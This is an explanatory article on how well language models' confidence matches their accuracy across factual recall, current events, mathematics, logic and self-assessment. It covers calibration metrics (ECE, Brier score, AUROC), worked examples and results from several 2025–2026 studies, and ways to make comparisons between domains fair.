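# How the calibration of language models differs between factual recall, current events, reasoning and self-assessment

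## What calibration is and how it is scored

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A language model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level. The idea has a long history in weather forecasting and applies to any system that attaches probabilities to its output. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared two image classifiers, a five-layer design from 1998 and a newer one with 110 layers. The newer one made fewer mistakes, but its confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older one's confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

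A language model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 85 in 100 of the answers it gives with 85% confidence should be correct. This has to be checked over many answers, because a single answer given with 85% confidence could be right or wrong. It also has to be checked separately for each kind of question. A model that states 85% confidence on both trivia questions and logic puzzles may be calibrated on the trivia but not on the puzzles.

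A calibrated model is still wrong three times in ten when it reports 70% confidence, as Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*. They also found no calibration figures in the technical reports of the major model releases since GPT-4. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) report the same for nine recent releases in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. Anyone who wants to rely on a model's "85%" therefore has to measure the model's calibration or judge somebody else's measurement.

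### Four kinds of question

Factual recall means answering questions about settled, widely documented facts, such as who wrote a well-known novel. A common test of it is TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with checked answers.

Questions about current events concern facts near or after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. They include forecasts, whose answers nobody knows when the model gives its probability, so the tester has to wait for the event before scoring them.

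In multi-step reasoning the model has to work the answer out. Mathematics problems and logic puzzles are the usual material.

In self-assessment, a model predicts whether it will succeed at a task. A tester can ask for this prediction on any trivia question or puzzle. Whether the prediction is correct depends on the model's later performance, so a model could answer many history questions correctly but be poor at predicting how well it answers them.

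### Where the confidence number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, showed GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each question with their own answer and asked for the probability, from 0 to 100%, that the answer was correct. A probability that the model writes out is its stated confidence. Any model with a text interface can provide one, but it depends on the wording of the request. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, held 99 trivia answers fixed for each of two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, and made the same request in two other ways, by paraphrasing it and by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers it crossed a threshold of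 0.8 solely because of the wording.

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and it computes a probability for each token given all the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as an answer gets longer, which makes long answers look doubtful, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 has a product of 0.648 and a geometric mean of about 0.87.

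Neither figure directly gives the chance that the answer is right. Different wordings of a correct answer split the probability between them, so each can have a low probability even when the model is confident of the fact. The text before the answer also affects its probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models on four question sets and measured their token probability in different contexts. The average was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Written-out working is a further problem, because once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token C is almost certain to follow. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) give this warning in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they also compare token probabilities with stated confidence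 for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. The token probabilities tended to be higher and were often slightly worse calibrated.

The remaining source is agreement between repeated samples. The tester asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the same answer comes back. This measures output consistency, or how concentrated the answers are on one option. The method's weakness is that a model can consistently give the same wrong answer. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per trivia question, and in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, all three repeated the mistake.

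No source of confidence scores is reliably the best. On those trivia questions, stated confidence was a much better guide to the errors than agreement. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that for GPT-4.1 mini on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, agreement had the highest correlation with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence). Neither result is firm, since the first rests on eight or nine errors per model and the second on 50 questions. Still, they are reason enough to distrust any calibration figure reported without the source of its confidence scores.

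Results also depend on when a model is asked for its confidence. Kale also asked for confidence before answering, telling the model not to solve the problem but to "simply reflect on your confidence of solving" it. On mathematics problems, Sonnet 4.6's confidence before answering distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, while its confidence after answering did so fairly well. On logic puzzles, however, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 34 points before answering to 47 after.

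The ideal confidence also differs before and after the model answers. Because models usually choose tokens with some randomness, a model may solve the same puzzle in six runs out of ten. Its ideal confidence before answering is then 0.6. Once it has given an answer, the ideal is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the earlier target capability and the later one response. Self-assessment is a forecast of success, so its target is capability, but most tests score it against a single attempt.

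### The scores

Every score needs a confidence between 0 and 1 for each question, and a mark of 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. The mark needs checking as much as the confidence does, because a right answer given with high confidence but mistakenly marked wrong looks like overconfidence. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, automatic matching rejected correct variants of a name, such as "Hazell" for "James Hazell". Checking every supposed error by hand and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 86% to 91%.

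Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bands of confidence, often ten of equal width. In each band it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then it averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\right|$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. An ECE of zero is perfect. ECE depends somewhat on how the bands are chosen, so figures from different studies are not strictly comparable. Michael and colleagues added an eleventh band for answers with exactly 100% confidence, whereas Meyer and colleagues used ten bands with equal numbers of answers.

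ECE drops the sign of the gap. A separate measure keeps it:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Overconfidence is mean stated confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, so a negative value means underconfidence. Across eleven models and a range of question sets, Michael and colleagues found a mean stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. Errors in opposite directions cancel in this measure, so it can miss miscalibration that ECE captures. A model that is 10 points overconfident on half its answers and 10 points underconfident on the rest has an overconfidence of zero but can have an ECE of 0.10.

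The Brier score needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the mark *y*:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A wrong answer given with 0.95 confidence scores 0.9025 and a right one scores 0.0025, while a model that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Even ideal confidence before answering does not bring the score to zero. For the puzzle that the model gets right in six runs out of ten, a confidence of 0.6 gives an average score of 0.24 against single answers. This is the variance of the outcome, and Yang and colleagues prove that it exactly equals the difference between scoring against single answers and scoring against capability.

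AUROC measures discrimination rather than calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Confidence assigned at random gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. On the trivia questions above, DeepSeek's stated confidence reached 0.956, while agreement between samples reached only 0.765.

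AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores, so subtracting 20 points from every score leaves it unchanged. It can therefore improve while ECE gets worse. In Kale's test, GPT-5.4's confidence before answering was much worse calibrated on mathematics than on trivia (an ECE of 0.381 compared with 0.195), but it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.719 compared with 0.567). Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense regard AUROC as the less useful measure for deployment because it does not show whether confidence matches accuracy. However, this depends on the task. A good ranking is enough to choose which ten answers in a hundred to check, but weighing the chance of an error against the harm it would do requires calibrated confidence.

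### The same 0.85 on facts and on logic

Suppose a model writes 0.85 after every answer and is right on 90% of a set of factual questions and 55% of a set of logic puzzles. All its answers fall into one band, so ECE is the distance from 0.85 to the accuracy: 0.05 on facts and 0.30 on logic. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the Brier score for a model with the same confidence *q* in every answer and an accuracy *a* as *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). That gives 0.7225 − 0.63 = 0.0925 on facts and 0.7225 − 0.385 = 0.3375 on logic. AUROC is 0.5 on both sets, because every comparison is a tie.

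This model's ECE is six times higher on logic questions than on factual ones, but the whole difference comes from accuracy, since its confidence behaves identically on both sets. The gap still matters to users, because a confidence of 0.85 will mislead them on the logic puzzles. However, it is not evidence that the model is worse at judging its logic answers than its factual ones, because its confidence does not distinguish one answer from another on either set.

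The same arithmetic affects comparisons between models. Across 40 comparisons, Yang, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between the difference in accuracy and the difference in ECE. The more accurate model tended to look better calibrated, but the ranking often reversed when they compared the models at equal accuracy. Real models lower their confidence on hard questions, but not by enough. This produces the hard-easy effect, in which models are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones.

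If the flat model wrote 0.55 after every puzzle instead of 0.85, its ECE would fall to zero, and by the definition it would be perfectly calibrated on logic. This would barely help its user. Of 100 puzzles, 45 answers would still be wrong, and the user couldn't tell which from the confidence because it would be the same for every answer. For the same reason, any confidence threshold would accept all the answers or none.

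Another model with the same 55% accuracy gives a confidence of 0.9 on half the puzzles and is right on 90% of them. It gives 0.2 on the other half and is right on 20%. This model is also calibrated, but a user who keeps only its 0.9 answers gets 90% of them right.

| Questions | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | always 0.85 | 90% | −5 points | 0.05 | 0.0925 | 0.5 |
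| Logic | always 0.85 | 55% | +30 points | 0.30 | 0.3375 | 0.5 |
| Logic | always 0.55 | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.5 |
| Logic | 0.9 or 0.2 | 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.85 |

Statisticians met this problem in weather forecasting. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) retells an example by DeGroot and Fienberg with two calibrated forecasters, one of whom always puts the chance of rain at 0.5, a "conservative but useless" prediction. What that forecaster lacks is sharpness, the extent to which the forecasts vary with the outcome. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the formula that connects the two properties:

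$$\text{Brier} = \text{outcome variance} - \text{sharpness} + \text{lack of calibration}$$

The outcome variance is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.09 on the facts and 0.2475 on the logic puzzles. The model that always writes 0.85 has no sharpness, so its Brier score on the puzzles is 0.2475 plus 0.30², or 0.3375. Always writing 0.55 would remove the calibration error and lower the score to 0.2475. The model that writes 0.9 or 0.2 has a sharpness of 0.1225, which lowers its score to 0.125. The flat model's Brier score is 0.245 higher on the puzzles than on the facts, with about 0.158 of the difference due to outcome variance and 0.087 to worse calibration.

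A model can sometimes lower its ECE by discarding information. Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, consider events whose true chances lie anywhere between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who reports each true chance exactly hardly ever gives the same number twice. If every distinct number forms its own band, each band holds a single outcome, 0 or 1, and the gap between forecast and outcome is at least one third. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the events accumulate. Wider bands reduce this effect but do not reverse it, because replacing all of a forecaster's numbers with their average lets gaps in opposite directions cancel and never raises ECE. The Brier score avoids this flaw because its expected value is lowest for the forecaster who reports the true chances. But it mixes calibration with the difficulty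 of the questions, so a low ECE counts in a model's favour only when read alongside both a Brier score and an AUROC.

Some language models come close to stating the same confidence for every answer. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, collected stated confidence from six models on questions about general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. For each model, the three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of all replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did. The small variation in stated confidence still helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.88 across the six models.

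## Comparing one model across several kinds of question

Researchers who test the same model on several kinds of question usually find it better calibrated on some than on others. But a higher ECE in one domain may mean only that the model gets more answers wrong there, as with the flat model of the previous section, which wrote 0.85 after every answer.

### Trivia, mathematics and logic

Kale's study of October 2026 gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same three sets of questions: 750 from TriviaQA, 500 problems that users had posted on Mathematics Stack Exchange, and 400 puzzles from RiddleBench, which tests deduction and keeping track of constraints. Both models stated their confidence before and after answering.

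| Model | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.567 | 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mathematics | 0.381 | 0.315 | 0.719 | 0.751 |
| GPT-5.4 | Logic | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.679 | 0.690 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Trivia | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.656 | 0.703 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Mathematics | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.500 | 0.791 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Logic | 0.341 | 0.472 | 0.767 | 0.695 |

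Both models had their lowest ECE on trivia. The 95% intervals are mostly ±0.02 to ±0.05, so chance variation in which questions Kale sampled cannot explain the gap between trivia and logic, though it could explain a smaller gap. For example, Sonnet's ECE on mathematics, measured after it answered, was 0.108 ± 0.064, which overlaps with its result on trivia.

Before answering, both models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on logic than on trivia, even though its level was much further from their accuracy on logic.

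Kale gives no accuracy for each set, but the published scores allow a rough estimate. If a model states much the same confidence throughout, its sharpness is near zero and its miscalibration is about ECE squared. Subtracting ECE squared from the Brier score then leaves the outcome variance, *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is accuracy. Sonnet's Brier score after answering was 0.114 on trivia, and 0.114 − 0.077² is 0.108, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 88%. On logic, 0.456 − 0.472² is 0.233, which corresponds to 37%. Some sharpness would raise the logic estimate, but not above 53%, because Sonnet was overconfident by 47 points and confidence cannot exceed 100%. So Sonnet probably got nearly nine in ten trivia questions right and four or five in ten puzzles.

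Kale capped every output at 450 tokens, roughly 300 words, which may have widened that difference. A trivia answer fits easily within the cap, but the working for a hard puzzle may not, and an answer that is cut off will normally count as wrong.

The rise in Sonnet's ECE on logic after answering is the most striking entry in the table and also the least secure. Three months earlier, *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) listed results for the same two models. All twelve AUROCs match the October ones to two decimals, as do ten of the twelve ECEs. The two largest ECEs differ. GPT-5.4's on logic before answering is 0.38 instead of 0.483, and Sonnet's on logic after answering is 0.27 instead of 0.472. With 0.27, Sonnet's calibration improves after answering rather than worsening. The October Brier scores fit the October ECEs, so a misprint there is unlikely, but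 the finding needs independent replication before anyone builds on it.

Kale also had two annotators sort 200 wrong answers by type of error. When a model had fabricated a fact or misused a theorem, its average confidence was 84% before answering and 76% after. Confidence was lowest for reasoning errors and in between when the model lacked the information. The change in confidence from before to after answering did not differ significantly between the three types (p = 0.366).

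Some of the difference in confidence comes from the definitions, because Kale defines a fabrication as something the model "confidently generated" and counts explicit hedging as a sign of missing knowledge. Still, the low confidence of the reasoning errors suggests that models are somewhat less confident in each wrong puzzle answer than in a fabricated fact, but give many more wrong puzzle answers. This simpler account fits the results better than the idea that models are especially bad at recognizing their mistakes in logic.

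### The same questions in Marathi

Kale then used Google Translate to put all three question sets into Marathi, which has tens of millions of speakers but far less text online than English. Two native speakers spot-checked the translations. Calibration changed little. GPT-5.4's ECE changed by at most 0.03 in any domain, and Sonnet's by at most 0.051, with the largest change on trivia.

Three native speakers also wrote 201 factual questions based on Marathi news reports that predate the models' training cutoffs. One question was which part of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree-felling in during 2022. The ECE before answering these questions was 0.421 for GPT-5.4 and 0.378 for Sonnet, compared with 0.205 and 0.122 on the translated trivia. AUROC fell to 0.521 and 0.558, close to guessing. After answering, the ECEs were 0.287 and 0.255.

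These local questions test factual recall, as TriviaQA does. Yet both models' confidence before answering was worse calibrated on them than on English mathematics, and Sonnet's was also worse than on logic. Knowing that a question tests factual recall is therefore little help in predicting calibration without also knowing how familiar the facts are. Kale points out that locality is not the only difference between the local set and the translated one. For instance, native speakers marked the local set by hand and gave partial credit.

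### Eleven models and the hard-easy effect

Michael and colleagues ran a larger comparison and preregistered it, committing to the main analyses before seeing the results. Their 11 models were overconfident by 9 points overall, but the amount differed greatly between question sets. The table gives averages over the models for four of the question sets.

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
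|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |

Confidence stayed between 82% and 92%, while accuracy ranged from 59% to 96%. SciQ and BoolQ both test general knowledge, but the models were underconfident on one and overconfident on the other.

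The LSAT average combines two groups of models with very different results. Four models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3 and two versions of Gemini 2.5) got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right, and ranged from 15 points underconfident to 4 points overconfident. The other seven got 29% to 45% right and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. All eleven answered the same 86 puzzles, so logic puzzles don't necessarily make a model overconfident.

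Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies the difficulty of its questions while keeping the task and wording the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess about an 80-year-old is very likely to fall within 20 years of the truth, while a guess about a 25-year-old will almost certainly be off by more than a year.

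LifeEval also supplies the true probability of success, from US life tables. For a guess of *k* years and a leeway of *r* years it is

$$P = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i$$

where *S*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that the person survives to age *i*, and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Scoring against *P* removes the luck of single outcomes, which ordinary questions cannot do unless the tester repeats each of them many times.

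At the hardest level, with one year's leeway, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. At the easiest level, with 20 years' leeway, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between the two levels, confidence rose by 46 percentage points, while the true probability rose by 82.

This is the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) describes an experiment in which 87% of participants passed an easy first level. Participants underestimated their chances of passing that level and overestimated their chances of passing the two harder ones.

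Michael and colleagues favour an explanation by regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it responds to difficulty less than accuracy does. Suppose that confidence rises by *b* points for each point of accuracy, and write *ā* and *c̄* for average accuracy and average confidence. Then on questions with accuracy *a*,

$$\text{overconfidence} = (\bar{c} - \bar{a}) - (1 - b)(a - \bar{a})$$

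If *b* is 1, overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. If *b* is below 1, overconfidence grows as questions get harder, and a *b* of 0 gives the flat model from the previous section. The two ends of LifeEval give a *b* of about 0.56, and a straight line between them changes from overconfidence to underconfidence as accuracy rises past roughly 66%.

A sensible forecaster who could not tell hard questions from easy ones would give them all the average success rate. The forecaster would then be calibrated over the whole collection but, without any vanity or wishful thinking, overconfident on its hard half and underconfident on its easy half. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, describe a similar account of human judgment by Don Moore and Paul Healy, in which people's estimates of their own performance are regressive, meaning too low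 on easy tasks and too high on hard ones.

LifeEval states the leeway in each question, so a model's failure to adjust its confidence is harder to attribute to not knowing the difficulty. The models varied greatly in how well they used this information. Michael and colleagues regressed each model's overconfidence on difficulty. A coefficient of 0 means confidence follows difficulty fully, and 1 means it ignores difficulty. The coefficient was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3 and 0.053 for DeepSeek-R1, and reasoning models generally did better. Some models had evidently seen the life tables in training, and 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's responses showed strong signs of it. The effect remained when they kept only the responses without such signs, though that left just 45 from DeepSeek-R1.

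### How far difficulty goes without any change of domain

If difficulty causes much of the gap between domains, there should also be large gaps within a single domain, and there are. *When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (2026) reports calibration for five open models, with confidence taken from their token probabilities. Average ECE was 0.110 on GSM8K (school word problems), 0.359 on the harder MATH500, and 0.632 on the 2025 AIME (a competition for strong high-school students). The 0.52 difference between GSM8K and AIME, both mathematics tests, is larger than any gap between domains in Kale's table.

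Changing the subject while holding accuracy roughly steady has much less effect. Xu and colleagues tested physics, chemistry and biology at three levels each, from high school to expert. GPT-4o's ECE was 0.04 on college biology and 0.434 on expert physics, but its accuracy also differed widely, at 96% and 43%. Where its accuracy was close to 70%, its ECEs were nearly identical, at 0.206 in high-school physics and 0.201 in expert biology. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the ECEs will have changed in newer models, but comparing subjects at similar accuracy is still a good way to read such a table.

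The ranking of domains by calibration can even reverse. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Exact calculation was the domain where nearly all the models were both accurate and well calibrated. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and word recall, and slightly underconfident on the unknowable facts.

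### Making the comparison fair

Accuracy is the most important thing to control for. The simplest way to do this is to give each domain an easy set of questions and a hard one. Yang, Wu and colleagues do this in their work on capability, using TriviaQA as the easy factual set and SimpleQA Verified as the hard one, with similar choices for mathematics and general exams. A tester can then compare hard factual questions with easy mathematics questions to see whether domain or difficulty affects the calibration score.

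A tester can also sort one large set of questions into levels of difficulty, as long as difficulty isn't judged from the answers being scored. It can be judged from other models' success rates or from separate runs of the same model. If the tester sorts by whether the scored answers were right, one group has 100% accuracy and the other 0%, so the first can only look underconfident and the second overconfident.

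When the sets are already fixed, reweighting can equalise them afterwards. Yang, Zhang and colleagues devised this for comparing two models, and the arithmetic carries over to one model in two domains. To bring a domain with accuracy *a*<sub>A</sub> to the accuracy *a*<sub>B</sub> of another, each answer gets the weight

$$w = \begin{cases} a_B / a_A & \text{if the answer is right} \\ (1-a_B)/(1-a_A) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

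The flat model was right on 90% of facts and 55% of logic puzzles. To match the accuracy on puzzles, each correct factual answer gets a weight of 0.55/0.90, or 0.61, and each wrong one gets 0.45/0.10, or 4.5. This weighting lowers the accuracy on facts to 55% and raises the ECE from 0.05 to 0.30, the same as for logic puzzles. The apparent difference between the domains disappears, as it should for a model whose confidence never changes.

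Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a few errors. With 100 facts, the ten wrong answers now carry 45% of the weight. Reweighting also assumes that the errors a model makes on easy facts resemble those it would make on harder ones. It is better to choose question sets of similar accuracy from the start. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared models, controlling for accuracy overturned the ranking much less often if the original accuracies were within 10 points of each other, so 10 points is a reasonable tolerance to aim for.

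The answer format affects how often a guess is right. Someone who knows nothing is right about half the time on true-or-false questions, a quarter of the time with four options, and almost never when the answer is open. A model that knows nothing and always states 85% confidence would therefore be overconfident by about 35, 60 and 85 points respectively. This makes it unfair to compare a model's calibration on open trivia with its calibration on multiple-choice logic, even if it knows both subjects equally well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used four options throughout and told the models that 25 meant a random guess. Guessing at random with 25% confidence gives a Brier score of 0.1875 on such questions, and five of the fifteen models did worse.

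Refusals can make domains hard to compare even when all the questions share a format. In the same test, several models declined to recall words from books, mostly for copyright reasons. The scoring rule replaced each refusal with a random answer at 25% confidence, which counts as perfectly calibrated guessing and may make those models look better calibrated in that domain than they are. Reporting the refusal rate for each domain lets readers see where this has happened.

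The comparison also needs to ask for confidence in the same way, and at the same point, in every domain. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compares estimates of success based on models' ratings of their confidence, their ability and the effort required. On the same standard questions, the estimates for Phi-4, a small model, exceeded its accuracy by 36 points when based on confidence, 24 when based on ability and 8 when based on effort. Wording the trivia prompt differently from the logic prompt could therefore produce a gap as large as many in the literature.

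Marking errors are easy to overlook and can distort comparisons between models. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, initially reported that among four small open models, the less accurate a model was on TriviaQA, the more informative its confidence. But the automatic marker had rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, missing 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. With corrected marks, accuracy rose by up to 13 points, and the perfect inverse ranking weakened on TriviaQA and disappeared on a second set of questions. Marking errors can also distort comparisons between domains, because a strict marker has little effect on multiple-choice puzzles but can make a model look overconfident on open trivia. This may partly explain GPT-5.4's ECE of 0.19 on TriviaQA. Testers should check a sample of the marks by hand in each domain.

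Confidence intervals show which differences are larger than chance would explain. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which the tester redraws the questions at random, with repeats, a few thousand times and recomputes the score each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval, which is best computed directly for the difference between two domains. The question sets should also be similar in size, because a small set tends to look worse calibrated than a large one. ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so random noise in bands with few questions raises the score. If the model samples its answers at random, the report should also include repeated runs. In ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's lowest reasoning setting had an ECE of 0.078, with a standard deviation of 0.027 across three runs.

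AUROC is worth reporting alongside ECE because changing only the proportion of right and wrong answers doesn't affect it, so average accuracy can't distort it in the mechanical way it distorts ECE. But AUROC does depend on how much difficulty varies within a set. Right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart when a set mixes very easy and nearly impossible questions than when all the questions are moderately difficult. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) therefore warns that AUROC still mixes a model's performance on the task with its ability to monitor that performance.

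### How much of the gap could survive

Yang, Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that puts a figure on the part due to accuracy. Suppose that a model's right answers have the same average confidence *μ*<sub>1</sub> in both domains, and its wrong answers the same average *μ*<sub>0</sub>. If the model is overconfident in every band, the two ECEs differ by

$$(a_{\text{easy}} - a_{\text{hard}})(1 - \mu_1 + \mu_0)$$

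Sonnet's estimated accuracy is about 88% on trivia and 45% on logic. If its right answers averaged 95% confidence and its wrong ones 80%, the formula gives a gap of 0.43 × 0.85, or about 0.37. Kale measured a gap of 0.395 after the model had answered. The inputs are plausible guesses, and they show that a difference in accuracy alone could produce nearly all of the measured gap.

Kale's July paper checks this more directly, using five open models of modest size and questions selected so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a set. When confidence was measured after the models answered, ECE averaged 0.27 on factual recall, 0.29 on mathematics and 0.35 on logic. This leaves a gap of 0.08 between facts and logic, a fifth of Sonnet's. Even that gap may not be due to the domain, because accuracy could still differ by as much as 30 points between sets. The order also varied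 between models. Before answering, Mistral-Nemo was worse calibrated on facts, with an ECE of 0.47, than on logic, with 0.37.

The four models that solved nearly all the LSAT puzzles allow another comparison, because they were about equally accurate on science and reading. In all three sets, Michael and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability for every option. Each cell gives accuracy, then overconfidence in points.

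| Model | Logic (LSAT) | Science (SciQ) | Reading (SAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95%, +4 | 98%, −4 | 94%, −7 |
| GPT-o3 | 97%, −15 | 98%, −15 | 98%, −22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97%, +1 | 98%, −2 | 99%, −6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97%, +1 | 97%, −3 | 99%, −10 |

A difference between domains remains here. All four models were 5 to 13 points less confident about reading than about logic, although their accuracy was about the same on both. For three of the four, logic was the best calibrated of the three domains or tied for best, the reverse of the usual ranking. The sets are small, with 86 puzzles and 173 reading questions, and accuracy this close to 100% leaves little room for overconfidence. Still, a true domain effect of several points seems likely, and it doesn't have to make calibration worse on reasoning.

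The evidence on discrimination is mixed. In Kale's five open models, AUROC after answering averaged 0.66 on facts and 0.59 on logic, and it was lower on logic for every model, though sometimes only slightly. Sonnet's AUROC after answering was also marginally lower on logic than on trivia, but GPT-5.4's was higher. *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found no systematic link between discrimination and domain difficulty across five models and three question sets, but it used the best scoring method for each model and set, which may obscure real differences.

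Differences within a domain can be at least as large as differences between domains. Cacioli measured the share of uncertainty about an answer's correctness that a model's token probabilities remove, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within TriviaQA, science and technology had the lowest value for all four models. Gemma 2's value was 0.079 on that topic and 0.275 on popular culture, a more than threefold difference that a single figure for "factual recall" would hide.

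None of these studies compares the same model's calibration on events after its training cutoff with its calibration on trivia, mathematics and logic under the same conditions. None of them varies domain and difficulty independently for a 2026 frontier model, either. That experiment would need an easy and a hard set of questions in each domain, with several hundred questions in each set and the same format and prompt throughout. It would not be expensive, since Michael and colleagues spent about $1,500 on all eleven of their models.

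## Testing confidence on factual recall

A language model's confidence usually comes closest to its accuracy on factual recall, as it did for both models in Kale's English comparison. This is partly because models are more accurate on popular trivia, and partly because of how they learn. During pretraining, the first stage of training, developers teach a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Like the Brier score, this score is best on average when the model gives the true probabilities. If texts disagree about the date of a battle, the model does best by dividing its probability between the dates in proportion to how often each appears.

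*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) turns this into a theory of when a base model, one that has only been pretrained, will be calibrated. The theory treats answers with the same meaning as one answer. It expects the model to be calibrated if the model could easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. This is plausible when the model answers immediately, as it does for most factual questions. It is less plausible when the model reasons at length first, because it would have to predict where that reasoning leads. In the paper's tests, base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including models with a billion parameters or fewer.

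### From base models to chat models

*How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Araki and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were calibrated on question answering, and concluded with "a relatively emphatic no". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) found good calibration in Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. The format was important because the model chose from a list of lettered answers, so different wordings of one answer could not split its probability. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but became significantly worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

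Kadavath and colleagues saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration across the large and varied set of tasks in BIG-Bench. This suggests that the hard-easy effect seen in chat models is not inherent in language models and that a base model's token probabilities can follow difficulty quite closely.

For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues introduced two measures that later work still uses. P(True) measures confidence after answering. The model is shown one of its own answers and gives the probability that it is true. These probabilities were well calibrated when the prompt included examples, and less so without them. Showing the model several of its other attempts at the question also helped. P(IK), short for "I know", measures confidence before answering. They trained a small addition to the model to predict how often the model's sampled answers to a question would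 be right. Trained on trivia alone, it could still partly separate the mathematics and coding questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong, but it was poorly calibrated on them.

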